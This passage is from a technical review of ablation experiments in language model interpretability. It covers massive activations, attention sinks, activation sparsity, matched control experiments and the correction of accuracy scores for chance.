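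This is reasonable evidence that position matters, but size is still relevant. Disabling parameters chosen for size did much more damage than disabling random ones, and the two special channels also had to be large to qualify. The evidence from channel 381 alone is weaker, because disabling it raised the loss only to 2.44, while disabling the same number of parameters chosen by size raised it to 2.72 or 3.21.

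Which of the two channels matters more also depends on the task, so no single ranking by size could predict the effects of disabling them. After training BERT further on specific tasks, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each channel in turn. Disabling channel 308 lowered the score for judging sentence similarity by 23.4 points and the score for judging grammar by 2.2. Disabling channel 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2.

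Large channels can also matter more together than separately. In GPT-2 large, disabling one channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, while disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

### Masking most of the first token

Interfering with the token that carries massive activations can sometimes help. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that this token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, so attention cannot adapt to the input. The paper's proposed remedy, WeMask, zeroes some channels of that token's input to attention in the layers after the massive activations appear. It picks the channels with the largest RMSNorm gains rather than those with the largest activations.

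In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10% of the channels raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%. Masking 70% gave 64.6%, and masking all of them cut the average to 37.9%. The largest improvement was on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Masking 70% raised that score from 66.2% to 74.0%. The method was less useful in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where adding the mask without further training lowered all five reported scores by up to 0.8 points.

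The choice of channels made an enormous difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Masked channels at the first token | ARC-Challenge accuracy in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Largest RMSNorm gains | 87.5% |
| Random | 57.5% |
| Largest activations | 29.1% |
| All | 29.7% |

Masking the largest activations did as much damage as masking the whole first token. WeMask could remove 70% of the channels with little effect, so it probably leaves the massive ones in place. Random masks would cover the massive channels in some layers but not others, which could explain why their damage falls in between. These results suggest that Qwen3-4B can work without most of the first token's channels but depends on its massive activations.

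### A moderate input that produces massive outputs

A channel can also have a large influence without being large itself. Mao and colleagues identified a gating channel in LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 at the input to the second layer's feed-forward block. In one example, its value at the first token is 8.8, while every other channel there is below 2 in magnitude. The block turns this input into outputs of around 400, so ranking all the model's activations by size would place the 8.8 far below the values it triggers.

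Because the gated feed-forward block multiplies two projections of its input, its output grows roughly with the square of a large value $x$ in one input channel:

$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

Each $\omega_j$ is the direction of one column of the block's last matrix, and $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the channel drives that column. For channel 894, one column supplies 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$, and nearly all of that column's weight is in the channels where massive activations appear. In the other five models that Mao and colleagues studied, the sum comes mostly from two or three such columns. They also found that the SiLU approximation behind the simpler quadratic formula of Sun, Canziani and colleagues is roughly accurate in LLaMA2-7B but not in the other models they studied.

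To check whether the channel itself mattered, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value into a chosen channel. Massive activations appeared when that value was in channel 894, but not when it was in channel 0 or 1742.

Mao and colleagues clamped the channel to different values at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share is normally 0.89. It stayed there for every replacement value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, and fell to 0.46 for values of −7.5 or below. The strongly negative values show that the channel can control the attention sink, although zero ablation alone would suggest that the two are unrelated.

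Mao and colleagues show that the massive activations are present when the channel is at 25 and absent when it is at −25, but what happens to them at zero is less clear. Ordinary tokens have values near zero in this channel and no massive activations, so setting it to zero might remove them at the first token too. If it does, the sink survives without them; otherwise, something else in the first token's vector must help to trigger them. The experiment measured attention, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on the channel.

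### Removing half of all activations

Zeroing four large activations ruins LLaMA2-7B, but zeroing about half of its small ones does little damage. TEAL, a method from *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024), zeroes small activations to speed up text generation. The hardware doesn't need to load weights that would be multiplied by zero. Each layer has seven weight matrices, and TEAL zeroes every entry of a matrix's input whose magnitude is below a threshold. It sets the thresholds using a sample of general text.

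Liu and colleagues found that the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks are roughly bell-shaped around zero. For a normal distribution, the smallest activations supply very little of a vector's squared length. If a threshold of $t$ standard deviations removes a share $p$ of the entries, the share of the squared length that it removes is

$$p - 2t\,\varphi(t)$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Half of the entries lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, and they supply only about 7% of the squared length. The second column of this table gives the shares for a normal distribution, and the others give the WikiText perplexities that Liu and colleagues measured.

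| Activations at zero | Squared length removed | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.07 | 5.87 | 3.12 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 5.09 | 5.94 | 3.13 |
| 40% | 3.5% | 5.22 | 6.21 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 7.1% | 5.43 | 6.67 | 3.50 |
| 65% | 17% | 6.62 | 9.06 | 4.28 |

In a vector of 4,096 channels, each of the 2,048 smallest activations supplies about 0.0035% of the squared length on average. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them takes away about 7.1% of the squared length, which moves the vector by about 27% of its length (the square root of 7.1%). Disabling a handful of small activations therefore cannot show that small activations in general are unimportant.

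TEAL also chooses the small activations separately for each token. A channel that is near zero for one token may be large for the next, so the results do not show that the same half of a model's channels can be removed for every token.

In the perplexity tests, Liu and colleagues applied TEAL only to the second half of each text, because most of the damage came from the initial tokens. They think attention sinks are the likely reason. If so, removing even small activations can cause damage when they belong to a sink token.

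An activation's size also doesn't fully determine how much it contributes to the next step. An activation of 0.1 that multiplies a column of weights with length 20 adds a vector of length 2, while an activation of 1 that multiplies a column with length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this but found that ranking by activation size worked well enough.

Larger models seem to tolerate more removal, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, 2026) and *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations* (Wang, 2026) both report. This trend may depend on the measure, though. Liu and colleagues found that their 70-billion-parameter models kept their task scores better than smaller ones, but at 65% removal, perplexity rose more for LLaMA-2-70B (37%) than for LLaMA-2-7B (31%).

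### Sudden repetition

Removing even more channels can make a model fail suddenly. *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. It compares two rules for choosing which channels inside the experts to compute. One keeps every channel whose estimated contribution exceeds a fixed threshold, and the other keeps the same number of top channels for every token.

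With a fixed threshold and about 13% of the expert weights in use, Google's Gemma 4 repeated the same phrases until it reached the 32,768-token limit in 674 of 792 answers, and it scored 11.7%. With a fixed number of channels and nearly the same share of weights in use, 145 answers reached the limit and the model scored 56.3%. The amount removed therefore cannot fully explain the repetition and the low score.

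Kim and Hwang suspect that a model with many missing channels rarely stops repeating itself once it starts. A simple calculation shows why this would produce an abrupt change, assuming each token has a small, independent chance of starting a permanent loop.

| Chance of a loop starting at each token | 100-token answers that finish | 10,000-token answers that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
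| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | less than 0.01% |

The same small increase in risk barely affects a short answer but ruins a long one. Perplexity would also not show it, because it is measured on existing text and the model never has to continue from its own repetitions. Kim and Hwang found that the two rules differed little on short likelihood tests but greatly in long answers.

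They also tested whether the skipped channels matter together. Each one contributes little, but a layer has thousands, so they added back a low-compute estimate of the skipped channels' combined output. With about 18% of the expert weights in use, this raised Gemma 4's score on an instruction-following test by 11.6 points and reduced the loops.

### What the model needs and what the task needs

An ablation disables channels in a model that was trained with all of them. If the model then fails, it needs the missing values, but a model trained differently might do the same task without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The share of heads with an attention sink shows whether the sinks disappeared along with the massive activations.

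| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| Bounded function of each channel instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |
| Learned gate on each channel of the attention output | 202 | 10.0 | 4.5% |

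All four alternatives predict text at least as well as the standard design and have much smaller peaks. Three still have attention sinks, but the gated model has few, presumably because the gate can reduce a head's output without the head having to direct attention to an unimportant token.

Another approach gives each attention head an extra learned key and value where it can direct unneeded attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 trained this way had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the peaks shrank, but their model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model with only the extra key and value added, the largest activation went from 1,416 to 1,512, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. When they also rescaled the weights during training to control their variance,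 the largest activation fell to 158 and accuracy rose to 52.0%. Rescaling alone gave a largest activation of 235 and an accuracy of 52.5%, so it seems to account for most of the improvement.

Existing models can also adapt if training continues after the ablation. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outlier channels after fine-tuning, the sentence-similarity score fell by 44.1 points. When they disabled the channels before fine-tuning, the score ended 1.6 points below normal. Qwen3-4B also recovered from having the first token's entire attention input masked. It averaged 37.9% on the five benchmarks when the mask was applied after fine-tuning, 62.2% when it was fine-tuned with the mask in place, and 64.4% with no mask.

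## Choosing the comparison: small, random and matched channels

The damage from an ablation means little without a comparison, because overwriting almost any part of a model may do some harm. One experiment on LLaMA2-7B compared zeroing the four massive activations with zeroing four of median size, a change roughly ten thousand times smaller. Because the comparison matched the number of activations but not the size of the change, it cannot show whether the massive activations have a special role or whether any change that large would have broken the model.

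This control rules out a weaker explanation, that overwriting any four activations breaks the model. Each of the other common controls tests a different explanation. If a control does much less damage than the original ablation, the explanation it tests becomes unlikely.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Equal number of small channels | Overwriting any few channels does the damage |
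| Equal number of random channels | The same, without picking channels that are unusually inactive |
| Change of equal length elsewhere in the vector | Any change of that length does the damage |
| Equal change in the token's root-mean-square size | The shift in RMSNorm's divisor does the damage |
| Other large channels | Losing any large channel does the damage |
| Same channels in other heads or layers | These channels matter wherever they are |
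| Original values written back | The code that overwrites activations does the damage |

When large values are rare, random channels are only a slightly better comparison than small ones, because a random draw will nearly always pick ordinary channels. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, defined as rows or columns of a weight matrix, that stay highly active on questions about general knowledge, mathematics, code and several languages. Zeroing 90 of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut its scores on all four benchmarks to zero, while zeroing 90 random neurons only lowered its MMLU score from 71.3% to 70.6%. But the first 90 were chosen for high activation, so zeroing them was also a larger change. Ji and colleagues therefore tried high-norm neurons, random neurons from the same kinds of module and much larger random sets, and none of these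 reproduced the collapse. The larger sets are especially useful because zeroing more neurons brings the total change closer to that of zeroing the original 90.

### One ablation, two conclusions

An invented example shows how much the choice of control can matter. A model scores 80% on a test. One of its channels has a value of 40 at every token, and 100 others each have a value of 4.

| Channels set to zero | Length of the change | Accuracy |
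|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% |
| The large channel | 40 | 50% |
| One channel of size 4 | 4 | 79% |
| All 100 channels of size 4 | 40 | 35% |

The last change has a length of $\sqrt{100 \times 4^2} = 40$. The large channel looks special with the count-matched control, since disabling it lowers the score by 30 points, while disabling a small one lowers it by 1. But it looks less important than its size would suggest when compared with the norm-matched control, where an equally long change to other channels lowers the score by 45 points.

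Both comparisons are correct. The model depends more on this channel than on a typical one, but the example gives no reason to think the channel matters for anything other than its size. The norm-matched control is also an imperfect match because it overwrites 100 channels rather than one, and any of them might hold something the test requires. Reporting both controls shows the reader how much of the conclusion depends on the choice of control.

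*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a real experiment. It used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Noël removed single features from Gemma-2-2B and measured the damage as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. The experiment tested whether an autoencoder's most rarely active features do more damage than equally rare features from a randomised one. The typical ratio was 0.68 for raw damage and 1.69 for damage per unit length of the change, with both confidence intervals excluding 1, so the same ablations supported opposite answers. Dividing by length may not fully correct for size, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length when the change is small.

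### Equal length, different disturbance

The simplest norm-matched control is a random direction, scaled to the length of the original change and added at the same tokens. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used this control when pushing Qwen 3.5-2B along a direction that separates English from Chinese. With an English prompt and a push at layer 18, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random pushes. The comparison was less clear in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, where random pushes also changed the language of some output.

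A norm-matched control can also remove a vector instead of adding one. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the features that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it answers after written reasoning, which made the model's answer much less probable. Removing random features used only in the direct answer, with the removed vector matched in length, had almost no effect. But removing an equal number of the most active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. The two sets may overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell whether the shared features matter because they are shared.

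Controls that remove channels have a geometric advantage over those that add a random vector. If a researcher zeroes a set of channels $S$ at one token, the squared length of the change equals the loss in the vector's squared length:

$$\|x\|^2 - \|x_{\text{zeroed}}\|^2 = \sum_{c \in S} x_c^2$$

Two zero ablations that remove vectors of equal length at the same token shift RMSNorm's divisor by the same amount and rotate the activation vector through the same angle.

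Zeroing the two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token cuts the RMSNorm divisor from about 46.4 to 0.50. Adding a random vector of the same length instead leaves those activations in place, raises the divisor to about 66 and adds noise much larger than the ordinary values. A better test of the divisor's effect would zero the two channels but keep the divisor at 46.4, its value in the intact run. If the model still failed, the smaller divisor could not be the whole cause.

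Random directions also tend to be too weak a baseline. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that directions drawn evenly from the whole space disturb predictions less than directions with the same statistical pattern as real activations. The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, which had seemed unusually harmful compared with evenly drawn directions, looked mostly normal against the more realistic baseline, although the result varied by layer. They also found that subtracting part of the original activation does more harm than making a change of equal length that doesn't. Zeroing always subtracts part of the original, so a random addition is probably an unfair comparison for it.

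A report should also state what the control holds equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested 304 inputs in which the correct next word is "is" or "are". Their reference intervention switched Llama's preference between the two words on 175 of them. They then rescaled an alternative intervention to match the reference. When they matched total length, the alternative failed on 11 of the 175 and succeeded on one other input. When they matched the KL divergence of the output, the two interventions gave the same result on all 304. In a smaller test with "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

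Two ablations matched to have equal KL divergence on a text do equal damage there by that measure, so matching on the output is useful only for comparing their effects on something else. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared learned steering directions with controls matched on how much they disturbed off-target output, and the learned directions still changed the target behaviour much more.

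No single matching criterion covers every relevant property. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of attention heads taken from Gemma 4 31B, found that disabling one head did 2.8 times as much damage as disabling heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times as much as disabling heads with similar output-weight norms.

### A large channel among other large channels

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos describe an effect that seemed specific to a massive activation until they matched the comparison for size. To test whether training actively regulates the activation, they took a partly trained 51-million-parameter model, rescaled the weights that write to one channel, and resumed training for 200 to 300 steps. They also trained an untouched copy on the same data in the same order.

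When researchers set the weights for the massive activation to zero, training rebuilt it, and when they doubled those weights, training reduced it again. A random channel with a matched weight norm responded less, which suggested that training regulates the massive activation in particular. But the two channels' activations also differed in size, which could explain the different responses.

They then compared two changes that raised the token's root-mean-square size equally, to within 3%. One doubled the massive activation alone. The other scaled up the 16 largest channels together, which changed the vector's direction one-eleventh as much. Over 300 steps, training removed 73% of the excess size in the first case and 71% in the second, compared with about 20% for a small random channel. The pullback therefore seems to depend on the token's overall size and not on which channel supplies it.

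Disabling single channels gave further support for this. McClendon and colleagues disabled the massive activation and six other large channels one at a time, then measured the gradient at the sink token. If the gradient depends only on the token's root-mean-square size, the gradient multiplied by that size should stay constant. The product was 0.94 with the massive activation disabled, within the range of 0.89 to 0.95 for the other channels.

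This is good evidence about regulation during training in one small model. It does not show which channels a fully trained model needs for its predictions, or that LLaMA2-7B would fail if it lost some other set of values. It matters for clamping experiments because a matched control overturned a conclusion that a random control had supported.

If some channels are similar in size to the largest one but none matches it exactly, a researcher can instead plot damage against size for many channels, fit a trend line, and check whether the largest channel lies above it. McClendon and colleagues warn against including the next-largest channels in the fit, because they can bend the line enough to make the largest channel look exceptional.

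Size is an unreliable guide to the importance of individual weights too. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found that zeroing a few previously identified weights multiplied the perplexity of OLMo-1B by 3,663. In five other models, zeroing weights selected only for their size had no measurable effect. Because the models differed, the comparison is suggestive but not a matched control.

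### When no other channel is large enough

A magnitude-matched control requires other channels of similar size. McClendon and colleagues check for them with a measure called isolation. They sort the 15 largest magnitudes at the sink token, $s_0 \ge s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_{14}$, and find the biggest drop between neighbours:

$$\text{isolation} = \max_{0 \le i \le 13} \frac{s_i}{s_{i+1}}$$

If the list starts 100, 80, 65, 50 and keeps falling gradually, isolation is about 1.3 and several channels are nearly as large as the largest. Isolation is 16 if the list starts 100, 80, 5, 4, where the top two channels are much larger than the rest.

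Their own small models stayed close to the first pattern, which made the matched comparison possible. Fully trained Pythia models follow the second pattern. In Pythia-410m, isolation rose from near 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. The top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000.

In LLaMA2-7B, if the 4,094 ordinary channels at the first token have a root-mean-square of 0.5, zeroing all of them moves the vector by only 32, about 1% of the change from zeroing the two massive activations. No selection of these channels could therefore serve as a matched comparison.

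Several partial substitutes remain:

- **Move the large values.** A researcher can zero the two massive channels and write their values into two random ones. The divisor and the vector's length barely change, so a failure would mean that later layers need the large values in those particular channels.
- **Match downwards.** Instead of looking for a bigger change elsewhere, one can make a smaller change to the massive activation. This tests how sensitive the model is to the channel for a given length of change, but not what happens when the channel is gone.
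- **Use an earlier checkpoint.** Pythia's public checkpoints include stages at which isolation was low. The result would apply to that stage of training and might not hold at the end.

Using one massive activation as the control for another is risky because one can compensate when the other is disabled. In Pythia-410m at step 16,000, disabling any one of the top three channels reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Disabling all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

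If none of these substitutes is practical, the researcher can still report that the model fails without these values. But there would be no control experiment to support the stronger claim that it fails because of what these channels do rather than how large they are.

### Pushing random neurons until a model fails

One can also ask how large a change has to be before an arbitrary direction breaks a model. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, took 24 random feed-forward neurons from each of six models. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed vector $v$. Liu added increasing multiples of $v$ to the residual vector $r$ until the output degenerated into repetition or scrambled text. The dose is the length of the added vector relative to the original:

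$$g = \frac{t\,\|v\|}{\|r\|}$$

Here $t$ is the multiple. At $g = 1$, the addition is as long as the residual vector itself.

The average collapse dose was between 1.37 and 1.65 in the five Qwen and Llama models. Two models that Liu added later, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, collapsed at 1.79 and 1.38. Gemma-3-4B collapsed at only 0.31. Nearly all of the length of its residual vector lies along a single direction, so a push that is small relative to the whole vector can overwhelm the other directions. The predictions for individual neurons were much less exact than the averages, explaining between 25% and 97% of the variation in collapse dose within a model.

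These neurons were chosen at random, so the collapses that followed changes to them don't show that they have a special function. A model's failure after a large enough change to a selected channel doesn't show that the channel has one either.

Converting these doses to angles lets us compare them with an ablation, since RMSNorm discards a vector's length and keeps its direction. A push at right angles to the residual vector rotates it by $\arctan(g)$. The collapse doses for Qwen and Llama correspond to rotations of about 54 to 59 degrees, and Gemma's to about 17 degrees. Zeroing the two massive activations rotates LLaMA2-7B's first-token vector by more than 89 degrees. The comparison is rough, because the ablation affects only one or two tokens of the prompt and LLaMA2-7B was not among Liu's models. Still, the ablation rotates the vector further than random directions typically had to in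 order to break similar models.

Testing only one size of intervention also doesn't show how the damage varies with size. Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of their highly active neurons by a range of factors and did the same to random neurons. As the factor moved away from 1 in either direction, performance fell steeply for the active neurons and much more gradually for the random ones. But the same factor changes a large activation more than a small one. Multiplying by 0.9 moves an activation of 2,600 by 260 and an activation of 0.2 by 0.02. Plotting damage against the length or angle of the change would make the two curves comparable.

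### Other heads and the original value

A natural control for disabling channels in an attention head is to disable the same channels in other heads. Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest rotary channels in 30 heads that copy information from earlier text, and then in 30 other heads from the same layers. In OLMo-2-7B, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.885 with the copying heads and stayed at 1.00 with the control heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell to 0.31 with the copying heads and 0.92 with the control heads. The number of channels, their frequencies and their depth in the model were the same in both sets, so none of these can explain the difference, but the control does not match the size of the values.

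Replacing each activation with a stored copy of itself tests the experimental setup, because the output should not change. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) includes four such checks beside every real intervention, along with 32 random interventions of equal norm.

Restoring the values later in the model can also show where the damage happens. For example, a researcher could zero the massive activations after layer 2 and restore them after layer 3, then repeat the run, restoring them later each time. If the model recovers when they are restored after layer 3 but not after layer 6, running layers 4 to 6 without them must have caused lasting damage.

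### Random draws, seeds and heads that share a layer

One random set of channels is not enough for a comparison, because the effect of disabling channels varies from set to set. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), a study of image models, disabling 140 selected channels reduced a model's response to a visual illusion by 43.8%. Across 500 random sets of 140 channels, the average reduction was 4.7%, but 95% of the results lay between a 21.4% increase and a 28.2% reduction. Comparing against only one of these sets could have made the effect of the selected channels look more or less unusual than it was.

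With $N$ random sets, of which $b$ do at least as much damage as the selected one, a simple p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + N}$$

One random set can never give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. The image study's 500 sets gave 0.008.

Extra prompts cannot make up for too few random sets. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares 26 features linked to self-correction with random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, using the same prompts and random seeds. Removing the selected features cut the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random ones raised it slightly, to 4.2%. But the comparison used only three random sets, so the lowest possible p-value from this formula is 0.25.

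The number of draws matters especially for zero ablation. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that results varied by 23.6% of their average with units set to zero, compared with 5.3% with added noise.

Running both ablations on the same prompts allows a more sensitive test. Bayram compared zeroing the slowest and the fastest rotary channels on 200 shared prompts. The results differed on 23 prompts, and in every case the model failed only when the slow channels were zeroed. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of such a one-sided result would be $2 \times (1/2)^{23}$, or about 1 in 4 million. This is McNemar's test, which ignores the prompts on which the two ablations agree. The effect also appeared with three random seeds, but those seeds changed only the test. Checking whether the finding would survive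 another training run requires separately trained models.

Heads in the same layer all read the same input, so they are not independent evidence. Bayram asked whether the copying heads in LLaMA-2-7B have larger query weights than its other heads. Treating all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007. A second test shuffled the labels "copying" and "other" 10,000 times, only within each layer, and counted how often the shuffled labels produced as large a difference, which gave a p-value of 0.43. The apparent difference between copying heads and other heads could therefore be a difference between layers.

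If the heads or channels selected for an ablation are mostly in early layers and the random ones come from the whole model, the comparison partly measures the effect of depth. Drawing as many random ones from each layer as were selected there avoids this.

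## Reading a collapse in accuracy

A model that has lost a skill completely can still score well above zero by guessing. Random guessing among $k$ answer options is correct $1/k$ of the time, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. On tests with open answers, such as arithmetic problems, guessing scores close to 0%. Zeroing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations cut its score from 68.95% to 36.75%. Guessing would average about 40% on those tests, so the model did no better than chance, even though it kept about half of its original score.

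### Correcting for chance

A simple correction measures how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{baseline} - \text{chance}}$$

The baseline is the intact model's score. A result of 1 means no damage, and 0 means the model is no more accurate than guessing. For LLaMA2-7B, the result is $(36.75 - 40)/(68.95 - 40)$, or about −0.11. Correcting for chance matters most when tasks have different numbers of options, as in this invented example.

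| Answer format | Chance | Intact | After ablation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Open answer | 0% | 90% | 60% | 67% |

Accuracy falls by 30 points in every row, but the model loses three quarters of its advantage on the first task and only a third on the last. Without the correction, a researcher might conclude that the ablation affects all three skills equally.

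The corrected figure becomes unreliable when the intact model barely beats guessing. If the model scores 52% on a two-option test, losing one point counts as losing half of the skill. Li and Subramani had this problem when they disabled circuits in OLMo-2-1B at different stages of training. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so they found the effects hard to interpret.

### Scores below chance

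Losing a skill lowers accuracy to chance but no further, so a score below chance must have another explanation, which is sometimes sampling noise. On 200 two-option questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200}$, or 3.5 percentage points, so noise could easily produce a score of 45%.

A score far below chance usually means that the model often fails to give a usable answer. On a two-option test, a model that gives usable answers to only 70% of the questions, and guesses on those, would score about 35%. The other possibility is that the model is consistently picking the wrong option. If it scores 10%, swapping all its answers would give 90%, so it must still have the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

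A test's scoring method determines whether a model can give an invalid answer. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the listed options and count the most probable one as the model's answer, even if all of them are unlikely. A broken model tends to favour one kind of option, such as the first or the shortest, so its score depends on how often that option is correct. Li and Subramani instead take the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Under this rule, a model that no longer answers in the expected format can score 0% even if it still ranks the right option above the others.

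LLaMA2-7B scored only about three points below the guessing rate. A small bias towards certain options could explain that gap, and the score is not evidence of a reversed rule.

### Measures to report beside accuracy

One way to separate the skill from the format is to compute the probability of the right answer among the valid options:

$$p_{\text{valid}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_{o} p(o)}$$

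The sum runs over the listed options $o$. Suppose an ablated model gives 0.02 to the correct option A, 0.01 to B, 0.005 each to C and D, and the remaining 0.96 to tokens that are not options. If one of those tokens is the most probable, the answer counts as wrong. But among the four options, A has a probability of 50%, twice the guessing rate.

Perplexity on unrelated text shows whether the model can still predict ordinary language. For longer answers, it also helps to count how many reach the length limit or repeat the same phrases. Reading a few dozen outputs can reveal problems that do not show up in these numbers, such as refusals, answers in another language, or correct answers in a format the scoring code does not recognise.

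A model can be damaged even when its average scores are good. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of compressed models as examples. In one, perplexity did not reveal failures on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. In the other, accuracy stayed similar even though some answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If 10 answers out of 100 change in each direction, accuracy stays the same, but a fifth of the answers are different.

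Accuracy doesn't measure how close a decision was. Suppose the right answer's logit (its score before the softmax) is 2.6 higher than the next-best answer's. An ablation could reduce that margin by 2.5 without changing the answer, and a further reduction of 0.2 would then make it wrong. When many questions have similar margins, a small increase in damage can make accuracy collapse. Plotting the average margin against the number of disabled channels would show whether the model itself deteriorates abruptly or only its accuracy does.

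### From a lower score to a function

Suppose a researcher disables some channels, and accuracy on task T falls to chance while a matched control does little harm. This shows that the channels perform T only if the model still works in other respects, T is not simply more fragile than other tasks, later layers respond normally to the altered activations, and the channels carry out part of T instead of maintaining something that T needs.

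A collapse in accuracy on one subject can come from general damage to the model. When LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations are set to zero, the model cannot predict ordinary text, so it would fail a test on any subject. A researcher who tested it only on history could wrongly conclude that the four activations store historical facts. Measuring perplexity and testing the model on a few unrelated tasks would reveal the mistake.

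Milder damage is harder to interpret because tasks differ in how many steps they require. Suppose an ablation lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95% on every task, and an answer is correct only if every step is correct.

| Steps in the task | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |

The damage per step is identical in both tasks, but the 20-step task appears to depend on the disabled channels far more than the one-step task. Harder tests also appear more dependent on these channels. If an ablation takes 1 off every margin, it changes the answer only on questions where the margin was below 1, and a hard test has more of these. Comparing tasks with the same accuracy before the ablation helps, but they may still differ in length, number of steps or typical margin. A better comparison uses two versions of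 one problem that differ only in the skill of interest.

### Activations outside the natural range

During training, later layers only receive activations that the model itself produces, but an ablation can give them quite different ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when each replacement value is ordinary for its channel. Suppose the natural values of two channels fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. For the same reason, clamping a channel to its own mean can create a combination of values that no text produces.

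Moving an activation outside its natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, for example because the next matrix multiplies it by zero. It is misleading if the change activates a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that separates two classes. One of its hidden units computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ and outputs zero if the result is negative.

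| Input | Class | Unit's sum | Sum with $x_3$ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | −2 | −1 |

The unit is inactive for all four natural inputs. To turn a class-B input into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the input (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the unit's sum to 0.5. The network now outputs A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that real class-A inputs never activate.

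The last column shows the same network with the third channel clamped to zero. That channel is normally 1 for every input, so it carries no information about the class, yet clamping it activates the silent unit for class A and not for class B. If a later layer used that unit's output as evidence for some other answer, the network could start to fail on class A alone, which would make the constant third channel look like a detector of class A.

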